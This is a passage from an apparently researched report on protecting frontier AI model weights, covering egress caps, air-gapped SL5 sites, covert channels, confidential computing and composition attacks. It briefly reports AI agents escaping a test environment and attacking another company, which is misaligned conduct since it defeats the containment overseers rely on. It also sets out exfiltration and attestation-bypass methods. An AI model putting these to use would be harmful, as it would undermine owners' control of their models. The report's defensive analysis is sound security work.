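The difficulty may be partly that Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a company that rents machines in someone else's building cannot easily replace the cables. This may be changing, as the October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* added a goal for the physical security of data centres, which the company said matters more as it builds more of its own.

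### The bandwidth control in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues go further and require a physical limit on everything that leaves a Weight Enclave, the inner zone whose systems have direct access to the weights. They want the limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", so it must work against slow theft as well as fast theft. Monitoring, traffic analysis and searches for hidden messages supplement the limit.

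Thiergart and colleagues state that the requirement assumes the models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where that is false, they say, the owner needs other controls. This is the same comparison Greenblatt makes, but the setting is easier because their draft covers a network with no public service on it, and what leaves the enclave goes to the company's own staff and less sensitive systems. To keep the volume down, they suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or having the model write only the plan of an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out.

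The cap applies to the company's own transfers too. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between enclaves, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

They leave the size of the cap open, to be set according to the model and the expected attacker, but the formula gives a rough estimate. A cautious owner would assume that the attacker can use the entire cap, since under full software compromise nothing inside the enclave can be relied on to limit the attacker's share. For the theft of 1 TB of weights to take at least a year, the cap would have to be no more than about 2.7 GB a day, or a quarter of a megabit per second. At two bytes per token (a word or part of a word), the figure Sarbakysh and Moskvin use for compressed text, that is about 1.4 billion tokens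 a day. This would give a thousand researchers 1.4 million tokens each, more than anyone can read in a day, but a hundred million customers only 14 each.

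## The case for physically isolated facilities

If a company only limits its outgoing data, a patient thief can still use the remaining capacity of its internet connection. Supporters of physical isolation would remove that connection. They would put the weights in a purpose-built site behind an air gap, with no network connecting it to the outside, so that a thief would have to send in a person or an object.

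The argument for isolation gets stronger as AI systems get better at hacking. An internet connection lets an attacker send commands in and take data out from another continent at any hour. A state can attack hundreds of companies over the internet without exposing its staff to arrest. AI has made this kind of attack much cheaper, as the $168 break-ins on AISI's Zero Energy range suggest, but it has probably done far less to cut the cost of bribing a technician or getting a drive past a guard. Removing the connection forces the attacker back to those slower and riskier methods. It also means the owner's safety no longer depends on finding software flaws before the attacker does.

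The isolation has to be physical for this to work. Many "isolated" networks still have a cable to the outside and rely on a device's settings to block traffic. Anyone who takes over the device can change those settings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPSWAT, a security firm that promotes data diodes, blamed the incident on containment that relied entirely on software.

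### The SL5 network and its enclaves

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) describes a network with two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no external connections and no public service. A company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models there. The inner layer consists of the Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights.

Most researchers would work in the outer layer, where they can write new code and try it quickly. Enclaves run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and the draft bans interactive programming inside them. If a protected model designs its own experiments, they run on confined machines in the outer layer. An attacker who takes over a researcher's computer therefore still has to get through the enclave's boundary and then move the weights out within its bandwidth cap.

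Each enclave has to fit in one building, so a company with several enclaves moves large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much separation an enclave needs from the systems around it, which could mean its own rack, room or building.

The outer network can cover several sites, including an office in San Francisco, so its air gap surrounds a group of buildings connected by long cables that a state could tap. The draft therefore puts two encryptors from different suppliers on each link, a practice the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two". Each device must also meet at least the third level of the US government's standard for encryption modules.

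Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several such encryptors can protect a long-distance link against a state. The devices run firmware, and an attacker who broke both could gain a network path into the outer layer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the stronger encryptors available to the US government and its contractors may be preferable, if the government cooperates. A company that kept everything at one site would avoid the problem, but its researchers would have to work there.

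### Rooms built for classified intelligence

The draft's building requirements draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone" built to an applicable part of those rules.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they cannot open and must block light and radio signals. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved locked containers, or within five if they are not. Weights on running servers would presumably fall under the five-minute rule.

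The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets stricter rules for cables than the government does. Ordinary government rules for classified rooms require hardened, alarmed conduits only for unencrypted traffic. The draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, encrypted or not.

The draft is weaker on who checks the building. A government agency normally accredits a room for classified work, but the draft would let the company's own chief security officer or site manager do it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much assurance this self-certification provides. A security officer whose employer has just spent billions on a site is under pressure to approve it.

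### Why construction would have to start now

Radio shielding and separate power equipment affect a building's walls and electrical design, so the draft calls for builders to plan for them from the start. The draft also requires security features that chip makers have to design in before they finalise a chip.

A company may have to start building an isolated site before it knows it needs one, because construction may take longer than the warning it gets. If a site takes three years to build and the company learns only six months ahead that a model needs this protection, construction has to start two and a half years before that warning. To have protection by 2028 or 2029, the company would have to start in 2026 or soon after.

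The SL5 Task Force proposes that companies prepare the slow parts now and decide later whether to accept the daily restrictions. The draft aims for a switch within six months of that decision. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, gives three to six months. The page also says that, on current plans, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have automated much of AI research, which is the situation the standard is meant for.

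*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also treats the matter as urgent, warning that inaction risks sabotage and the theft of highly valuable intellectual property. Any data centre that a company finishes to ordinary standards in the meantime may later hold the weights of a future model.

Some of the preparation for an air gap is cheap. The forum post *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to an AI company's head of security, suggests laying extra network cables now and leaving them unused. It also suggests recording which websites employees use, with their consent, so that the company knows what would stop working behind an air gap.

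Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he argues that companies won't pay for them without help, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind rivals that spent less on security. He wants the US government to own the sites and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

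The timing argument is good, but it supports some purchases better than others. Land, spare conduits and a prototype will be useful under almost any later version of the standard. Shielding is riskier to buy while Thiergart and colleagues are undecided about how strong it must be.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

A site that only runs trained models is easier to isolate than one where people develop them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such a site, intended to meet SL5. The design divides the system into partitions, connects them with data diodes, and uses mathematical proof to check the rules for passing messages between them. It also gives each component as few features as possible, to leave attackers less to exploit.

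*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a systems engineer, reaches similar choices. Comer and Young started with the losses that the owner must avoid, instead of a catalogue of attacks. They then listed the steps needed to run an AI data centre and removed as many as they could. This left a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries, minimal staff, and users who accept delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

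The example below follows one question through a site of this kind to illustrate how the parts could fit together. The numbers are invented.

An emergency planner asks the model to compare two evacuation plans. Her terminal signs and encrypts the question and sends it to a receiving machine at the edge of the site. That machine passes the question through a diode that only lets data travel inwards. The diode can't return an acknowledgement, so the receiving machine sends the message several times in case part of it gets lost. On the other side, a small program checks the signature, length and format, and discards any message that fails. The question then goes to the partition that holds the weights, where the model writes an answer.

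The answer goes to a separate outgoing partition, where another small program checks that it matches a question the site has received and is no longer than, say, 4,000 bytes. The program encrypts the answer for the planner and sends it through a second diode, which points outwards. Her terminal decrypts it.

Together, the two diodes still let data travel both in and out. An attacker who controls the inner computers and can submit questions could send commands as questions and receive pieces of the weights as answers. The diodes stop weights from leaving on the incoming line and commands from entering on the outgoing line, so all data must pass through one of the two checking programs. The rate of leakage then depends on how many answers the site sends. If it sends 10,000 a day and the attacker fills every one with stolen data, stealing a terabyte would take about 68 years, or a little over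 four if the attacker first compresses the weights 16-fold. A public chatbot sending 100 million answers of the same size each day would leak the full terabyte in two and a half days.

RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. Fixed software would be a serious burden for a company that releases a new model every few months, because every replacement means reopening the most sensitive part of the site.

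Other buyers may accept those terms to protect their own data. *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), recommends air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, mainly to keep users' data away from cloud companies. Such organisations could be the first customers for RAND's design, even if they worry little about stolen weights.

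RAND also claims that builders can make these sites today with proven technologies. This is believable for the individual parts, since power stations and military networks have used data diodes for years. The claim is weaker for a whole site, because nobody has publicly tested one against a capable attacker, and RAND itself recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. Nevo wrote in his earlier essay that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's top-priority operations. RAND's design is consistent with this, since it limits how the AI can be used in order to protect it. Nevo would also begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turns out to be dangerous only after training.

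### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so the attackers relied on infected USB drives. Once inside, Stuxnet exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

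The US military suffered another breach in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The malware on the drive, known as agent.btz, spread to both unclassified and classified networks. Lynn described it as ready to pass military plans to a foreign power, but he did not report a confirmed theft.

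Both cases are evidence that a capable state can get malicious code into an isolated network, but weaker evidence that it could get a model out. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, carried its own instructions and never had to send anything back. A thief who wants a terabyte of weights has to move about two million times as much data out of the network.

The drives got in because people still had to move files across the gap, and staff at an SL5 site would have to as well. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to wait in physically separate staging areas until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing whatever the screening flags. But they say reliably detecting malicious content is an unsolved research problem. A careful owner would therefore assume hostile code will get in, and rely on limiting what can leave.

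Drives are also the fastest way to get weights out. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so one person who isn't searched could carry out data that enforced delays would otherwise hold back for decades. Destroying drives on site after use would keep most of them from leaving, but those that carry weights between enclaves would still have to leave.

### Leaks by radio, sound, light and power

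Malicious software can also send data out of an isolated computer without a cable or a drive. Computers give off radio waves, noise and light, and their power use varies slightly. A program can control any of these to send a message. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many such channels. Their software has sent data by changing the speed of a fan (*Fansmitter*, 2016), flickering a hard drive's activity light (*LED-it-GO*, 2017), varying the processor's load to change the current in the power line (*PowerHammer*, 2018), and making a computer's memory emit radio signals (*RAMBO*, 2024).

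The table sets the highest speeds they reported against a terabyte of weights and against a 256-bit encryption key. The times are simple division.

| Channel | Reported speed | 1 TB of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | About 1 million years | 17 minutes |
| Power line, tapped at the main electrical panel | 10 bits a second | About 25,000 years | 26 seconds |
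| Power line, tapped near the computer | 1,000 bits a second | About 254 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Radio waves from memory | 1,000 bits a second | About 254 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Hard drive light | 4,000 bits a second | About 63 years | 0.06 seconds |

An attacker could copy out a smaller model sooner. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about three and a half years to copy at 5,000 bits a second.

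Such leaks also matter to outside inspectors. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes how inspectors could check what a data centre is running by tapping its network traffic. Those taps would miss anything sent by radio or sound.

The times in the table assume one transmitter and an uncompressed file. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut 254 years to about 16. An attacker who controls a whole data centre also has thousands of machines. If 1,000 of them each sent a different part of the file at 1,000 bits a second, the uncompressed terabyte would take about 93 days to send. This would be very hard in practice. Guri's team worked with ordinary computers in laboratories, and the radio receivers had to be within a few metres. In a machine hall, 1,000 signals would interfere with one another, and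 someone would have to hide receivers among the racks and collect their recordings. Still, the times in the table are long partly because they assume a single transmitter, so an owner shouldn't rely on them alone.

The construction rules address each channel. Soundproof walls contain fan noise, the ban on windows keeps light from escaping, and dedicated power equipment hides changes in current. For radio, the draft adds shielded racks inside the shielded building. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. In open air, a signal would weaken that much if the receiver moved about 100,000 times farther away. These measures work even if the attacker controls all the software, but a badly fitted door or a new hole for a pipe can weaken them.

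### Why a key is easier to steal than the weights

Model weights are protected against slow leaks mostly by their size, but an encryption key is too small to be protected this way. A 256-bit key fits in 32 bytes, so a terabyte of weights is about 31 billion times larger. Even fan noise could carry a key out within minutes. An egress limit wouldn't protect the key either. A cap of 2.7 GB a day, strict enough to make stealing a terabyte take a year, would still let out 84 million keys a day.

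A key is useless without the file it unlocks, which normally stays inside the site. But the SL5 design also sends encrypted copies of the weights between buildings on drives. An attacker who secretly copies one of those drives can keep the terabyte of unreadable data for years and decrypt it if the key later leaks, by radio or through a bribed employee. The bandwidth cap doesn't prevent this theft, because the weights leave the site on a drive.

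An owner can limit the damage by using a new key for every drive and erasing the key once the drive has arrived. Until the key is erased, guards have to protect the drive almost as carefully as if it were unencrypted, unless the key stays in hardware that never reveals it to the surrounding computers.

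## The case for weights that only approved hardware can decrypt

Some security engineers would keep the weights encrypted on every disk, in every backup and on every network, and let only a chip that has passed a check decrypt them. A thief who copied the whole file could not read it, because the key would exist only inside hardware the owner has approved.

Encrypting weights so that only approved hardware can decrypt them is attractive for companies that rent machines in someone else's building, because they can still refuse to release a key to a machine that fails the hardware check. Encryption also doesn't limit how many answers a model can send, so it suits a public service better than a strict limit on outgoing data does.

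Running programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is called confidential computing, and running a finished model this way is called confidential inference. The chip still has to decrypt the weights to use them, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are too immature for models of this size. The fullest public design is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Irregular's chief executive also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, which strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where it is available.

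Much of the demand for this hardware comes from customers who want to hide their own data. The Canadian AI company Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read what customers send to its service (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The same hardware can protect weights, but then the customer may be the one trying to steal them.

### From power-on to the first answer

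The steps below show how a company could load its model onto a rented server with eight NVIDIA accelerators. They combine the general design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the description of NVIDIA's chips in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of accelerator.

1. The server powers on. Each accelerator contains a key that the factory fused into the chip, and its root of trust uses that key to establish the chip's identity. The chip then loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and nothing can change that firmware until the next reset. The owner trusts NVIDIA's design, its factory and its care of the signing key.

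2. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer whose memory the host cannot read. As it starts, the hardware records measurements of the code, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single byte. The owner now also trusts Intel or AMD, which make the main processor, and whoever reviewed the measured code.

3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a session key with the accelerator's firmware. The two then encrypt what passes between them, so a device listening on the connector learns nothing useful. The owner trusts the driver to keep the session key secret.

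4. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which chips and code are running. The statement includes a new public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with this key, but only the virtual machine that created it can decrypt the message. The owner trusts that nobody has stolen the chips' signing keys, since a thief who had one could forge a statement about a machine that doesn't exist.

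5. A key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it back. The host passes the message along but cannot read it. The owner trusts the key service and everyone who can edit its list.

6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again under the session key and puts them in memory that the accelerator can reach. The accelerator copies them into its own protected memory and decrypts them there. The weights have therefore been readable inside two chips, and the owner trusts the memory protection of both.

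7. The accelerators exchange data as they share the work. Blackwell encrypts these links for up to eight accelerators. Hopper's eight-accelerator mode leaves them unencrypted, a choice that NVIDIA made to improve performance, so an owner using Hopper has to trust everyone who can physically reach the links.

8. A customer's encrypted prompt arrives, the model runs, and an encrypted answer leaves. The owner trusts the serving program to put nothing in that message except the answer.

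The owner has to trust a lot, but not the host's operating system, the cluster management tools or the cloud company's administrators. An attacker who controls all of these can stop the model from running, but cannot read its weights as long as everything the owner does trust works. Few other controls remove the need to trust so much ordinary software without requiring a special building.

The eight-accelerator limit matters for large models. Two terabytes of weights fit on eight accelerators only if each has at least 250 GB of memory, plus space for the calculation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack of its newer Rubin accelerators, which would remove the limit if the product works as described.

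### Who can change the key service's list

The key service's decision is only as reliable as the computer that makes it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

A cloud provider's built-in key service is the most convenient option, and it may already be able to check attestations. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy to grant themselves access and decrypt the file, all without attacking a chip. This option fails under full software compromise because the attacker controls the administrator's computer.

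A company can instead run the service on its own machine outside the cloud. The messages then cross an outside network, and the company has to build software that stores keys safely and checks attestations correctly. An error in the signature check could let an attacker substitute a malicious program and still receive the key. If the machine is an ordinary server, an attacker who fully compromises its software defeats this option too.

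The third choice is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, meeting RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively means doing this. The design is awkward to build because some current TEEs have no permanent storage. On those, the key has to stay in the encrypted memory of a program that must never stop running.

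Owners can reduce the risk further by keeping the key service disconnected until a server needs to load the model. They also have to remove old programs from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can start an old version with a known flaw on genuine hardware, pass the check, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

The design covers only inference. If a company trains its model outside a TEE, training produces an unencrypted copy of the weights, and an insecure backup of that copy would make the rest of the system pointless. The company has to either destroy all such copies once it has encrypted the model or train the model in a TEE as well.

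### Weights on a customer's own machines

Some customers want to run a proprietary model on their own servers. The model's owner then has to assume that a server administrator may want to steal the model. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* offers a blueprint for this case.

NVIDIA's blueprint builds on Kubernetes, the usual software for running programs across a cluster. Kubernetes normally lets many programs share the host's operating system. In NVIDIA's version, each group of programs gets its own small virtual machine with a stripped-down operating system, and a key broker releases the decryption key only after attestation. The blueprint treats the host's operating system, its virtual machine manager and the cloud provider as untrusted, which is close to assuming full software compromise. It does not cover attacks that shut the service down or,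 more importantly for weights, flaws in the program that serves the model.

*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique for the Agentic AI Foundation, explains the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company released in September 2026. The manifest adds a signed set of release conditions that travels with the model. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the evidence that a machine must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, which is the organisation that runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker must be set up in advance to accept a particular manifest, because an attacker could otherwise supply a different one with its own valid signatures.

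The broker issues a single-use challenge that the reply must include, so an attacker can't replay another machine's attestation. It then encrypts the key for the machine that answered. Permission also expires, and a server that doesn't renew it on schedule must stop serving the model and erase its key. This lets the builder withdraw a model, but it doesn't protect weights that somebody has already copied out of the TEE.

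OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the server together in one ordinary Python program, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The broker releases the key for an approved measurement and withholds it for a changed one.

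A public suite of 91 tests also passes. These tests use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator, so they show only that OPAQUE's code follows its own rules, not that any chip keeps weights secret. Siddique acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation article that the suite is a self-test without independent certification, and that changing a setting in Python cannot prove that a real server has erased its key. Help Net Security points out that the broker also cannot distinguish a chip's genuine signature from one an attacker made with a key extracted from the hardware.

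### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself regardless of what the rest of the computer does. The table compares their main requirements with what NVIDIA describes.

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in root of trust, with an identity key from the factory | Present in both | The draft names no specific gap |
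| Accelerator controls the host's access to its memory | Works together with a TEE in the main processor | Control by the accelerator alone |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell, up to eight; absent from Hopper's eight-accelerator mode | Larger groups |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Basic physical attacks, such as listening on a connector | Sophisticated physical attacks |
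| Only signed code runs, down to single operations | Signed firmware; other code checks rely on the main processor's TEE | Protection against harmful combinations of operations |

The draft also requires an accelerator to cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and to finish encrypting the results before restoring access. Accelerators must authenticate one another without relying on the host, and buyers should test a sample before accepting delivery.

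Blackwell's reliance on the main processor is its most serious weakness for an owner who expects attackers to break any software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a single protected domain that spans the main processor and the accelerator. The main processor's part is a virtual machine with its own operating system and driver, and it handles the session key and the unencrypted weights. A flaw there can expose the model even if the accelerator works perfectly. NVIDIA's stripped-down operating system gives an attacker less to exploit, but it still contains much more code than a byte counter needs.

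Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the key is available only inside the accelerator. The main processor then needs no TEE, because it passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues urge companies to press chip makers for such features while new designs can still be changed. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

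### Harmless operations that add up to a theft

Even an accelerator that runs only signed code can leak the weights. A language model runs as many small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a result to another part of memory. Software on the host computer normally sends the accelerator the list of operations to perform. In a composition attack, a compromised host combines permitted operations into a list that nobody approved.

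For example, an attacker could copy the weights using two permitted operations. The first is multiplication. Let W be a table of weights and I the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then W × I = W, so an accelerator that multiplies the weights by I outputs a copy of them. The second operation sends results to the customer, who in this case is the attacker. Ordinary answers require both operations, and both have valid signatures. Encrypting the result doesn't help, because the attacker has the decryption key.

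Thiergart and colleagues see two promising answers. One is to check the whole list of operations. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this built for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. The design trusts only the accelerator and treats the entire host as hostile. The accelerator receives the encrypted model and decrypts it only after removing the host's access to the relevant memory. Before the model runs, it also checks the list of tasks and the code for each one. If the host has added an extra copying task, the list fails the check.

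Dhar and colleagues did this by changing the accelerator's firmware, without new hardware, and the model ran less than 1% slower in the examples they highlight. The largest model they list has 13 billion parameters, and it ran out of memory on long inputs. A trillion-parameter model is about 77 times larger and would have to run on many accelerators at once. They also exclude attacks through side channels, such as timing or power use. Their work is good evidence that an accelerator can work without a trusted host, but weaker evidence that a company could run a frontier model this way.

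The other approach is to give the host fewer operations to combine. Engineers can fuse many small steps into one program and verify that it does not leak data, either alone or together with the other permitted programs. If the host can only submit a prompt and receive an answer, it cannot request W × I. Thiergart and colleagues note that companies could do this without the chip maker's help, but their software would be more complicated.

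Both methods suit a finished model that repeats the same calculation. They are harder to use in research, because researchers keep changing the calculation, and those who study a model's internal workings need to read some of the numbers that the controls are meant to hide. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these methods can work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, or even for inference at the scale they expect.

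### Stolen disks, hostile hosts and flawed programs

Ordinary encryption and confidential computing protect weights if a disk is stolen or the host machine is hostile, but not if the approved program has a flaw. Calling weights "encrypted" or "protected by hardware" can suggest protection in all three cases.

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, and companies can use it today without a special accelerator. The weights stay secret as long as the thief doesn't also get the key or find a way to break the encryption years later.

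Protecting weights from the host machine requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), attestation and a key service that the host cannot control. Current products provide useful protection if the chips are sound and no sufficiently skilled attacker tampers with them physically. Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs, so this protection is weaker than the protection for disks.

Neither of these protects the weights from a flaw in the approved program. An attacker could open an ordinary customer account and send a malformed prompt that exploits a bug in the code that reads requests. The attacker's instructions would then run inside the TEE, where the weights are readable, even though the server had correctly started the right program, passed attestation and received the key. A new attestation might still pass, because the measurements describe the code the server loaded, and the attacker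 has changed only what that code does in memory.

Several sources acknowledge this. NVIDIA says its blueprint does not cover application vulnerabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in code that reads data could let an attacker run code inside the TEE, and they name the Linux kernel and PyTorch, a large library for running models, as possible sources of flaws. In the Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique makes a similar point about code that leaks by design: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function."

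Owners can make such flaws rarer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a program with as few outside components as possible and source code that all the parties can inspect. They also suggest that several parties compile the code separately and compare the results, which would expose a backdoor added during compilation. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data. Such an audit is better at finding a deliberate export function than a subtle bug, and attackers too can use AI systems that search for bugs.

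TEEs can make this sort of theft harder to notice. They switch off debugging tools and performance counters so that a hostile host cannot use them to spy on the program, but this means the owner's security staff cannot use them either. The attacker still has to move a terabyte through the host and out of the building, so a limit on outgoing data would slow the theft even when the encryption no longer helps.

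## The case against making these controls the priority

Slow cables, isolated buildings and hardware encryption protect weights from an attacker who has already broken the software. But they are expensive, and a company has good reason to spend on other things first, because its ordinary security is probably unfinished and an attacker can get much of a model's value without taking the weights.

### Finishing ordinary security first

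Many serious break-ins still start with a leaked password or key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys developers had left in the code. In another case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

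The group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. An attacker could take model weights just as easily from any network that doesn't limit outgoing traffic. The group's victims also included an airline and an energy company, whose defences may be weaker than a leading AI company's.

Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an amateur (OC1) could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and staff who fall for a trick. These attacks mostly work because of the defender's mistakes. The experts were rating ways to steal training methods, but most of the 44 attacks they considered come from RAND's earlier list of attacks on weights.

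RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out what it would take to stop organised criminals and insiders. It lists 262 controls, adapted from the US government's general security catalogue (NIST Special Publication 800-53) and aimed at 31 highly feasible methods of attack. A company can add them in stages, and RAND designed them to take six to 12 months to put in place.

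A year of work on existing systems almost certainly costs far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo estimates for full-scale SL5 sites. It also helps sooner, since the target date in the SL5 draft is 2028 or 2029. And it helps against more attackers, because criminal groups and disgruntled employees far outnumber the states that would spend $1 billion on one theft. A company that builds an SL5 site first can still lose its weights to an employee whose access nobody reviewed.

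This argument is weaker if AI gives ordinary criminals the skills of a state. Anthropic concluded from its cases that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. That makes leaked keys more dangerous, which is a reason to fix them quickly. But SL3 is meant to stop a crime syndicate of ten professionals with $1 million. If a few hundred dollars of computing now buys similar skill, as the Zero Energy results suggest, SL3 may stop fewer attackers than RAND intended.

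RAND does not treat SL3 as a reason to delay SL5. It published its design for SL5 inference sites in the same year, and in 2024 it had already called for investments "starting today" well beyond what companies seemed likely to make.

### Cost and competition

Competition also limits what a developer will do for security. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards, including security for model weights, that it plans to have as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that reasons this way is unlikely to hold back a model until an isolated site is ready while a rival is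 close behind.

One reasonable argument against prioritizing these controls is that they protect only the companies that adopt them. Suppose one company spends three years and $20 billion on SL5 sites, while a rival six months behind spends nothing on security. A state that wants a frontier model can steal the rival's. The careful company has then delayed the thief by about six months, and may have lost customers and researchers.

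However, a company's reluctance to pay is poor evidence that the protection isn't worth its cost. IAPS, like Nevo, expects private firms to underinvest in security because others bear part of the harm. The competition argument therefore supports common rules or public money more than it supports leaving weights exposed.

The burden on staff may be a bigger drawback than the expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work as measures to protect training methods from the strongest attackers. Their experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, but those who favoured strong security did not generally dispute the burden.

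### What an attacker can get without the weights

Even if a company pays for all these controls and the weights never leave, an attacker who takes over the servers can still run the model there, as Greenblatt pointed out. The attacker may need only a stolen API key, the password that a customer's software uses to call a model over the internet. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such requests look like a paying customer's, so an egress limit or an encrypted chip won't stop them.

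An attacker could also steal training methods, which may be worth more than any one model. RAND calls these methods algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of unpublished improvements could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing it would otherwise take.

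Unlike stolen weights, stolen methods are useful only to someone with data, engineers and enough chips for training. But a well-equipped rival can use the methods in every model it trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. A thief who learned the technique before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

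Some methods are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these methods lack a "size defense". The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally give secrets away at conferences or parties.

Small files are also hard to protect with an egress limit. Developers often customise a finished model by training an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues put a typical adapter at 10 to 200 MB and calculate that a thief could extract a 100 MB one in 2.4 hours under a limit of 1 GB a day. They assume the organisation runs a public model with a private adapter, so the adapter contains everything the organisation added and the thief can download the rest. If the base model is secret, the adapter is of little use alone.

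The table compares four secrets behind the same cap, assuming the thief can use all of it. The sizes are illustrative.

| Secret | Size | Time to leave at 1 GB a day | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 2.7 years | Chips to run the model |
| Adapter | 100 MB | 2.4 hours | The base model |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 3 minutes | Chips, data and engineers |
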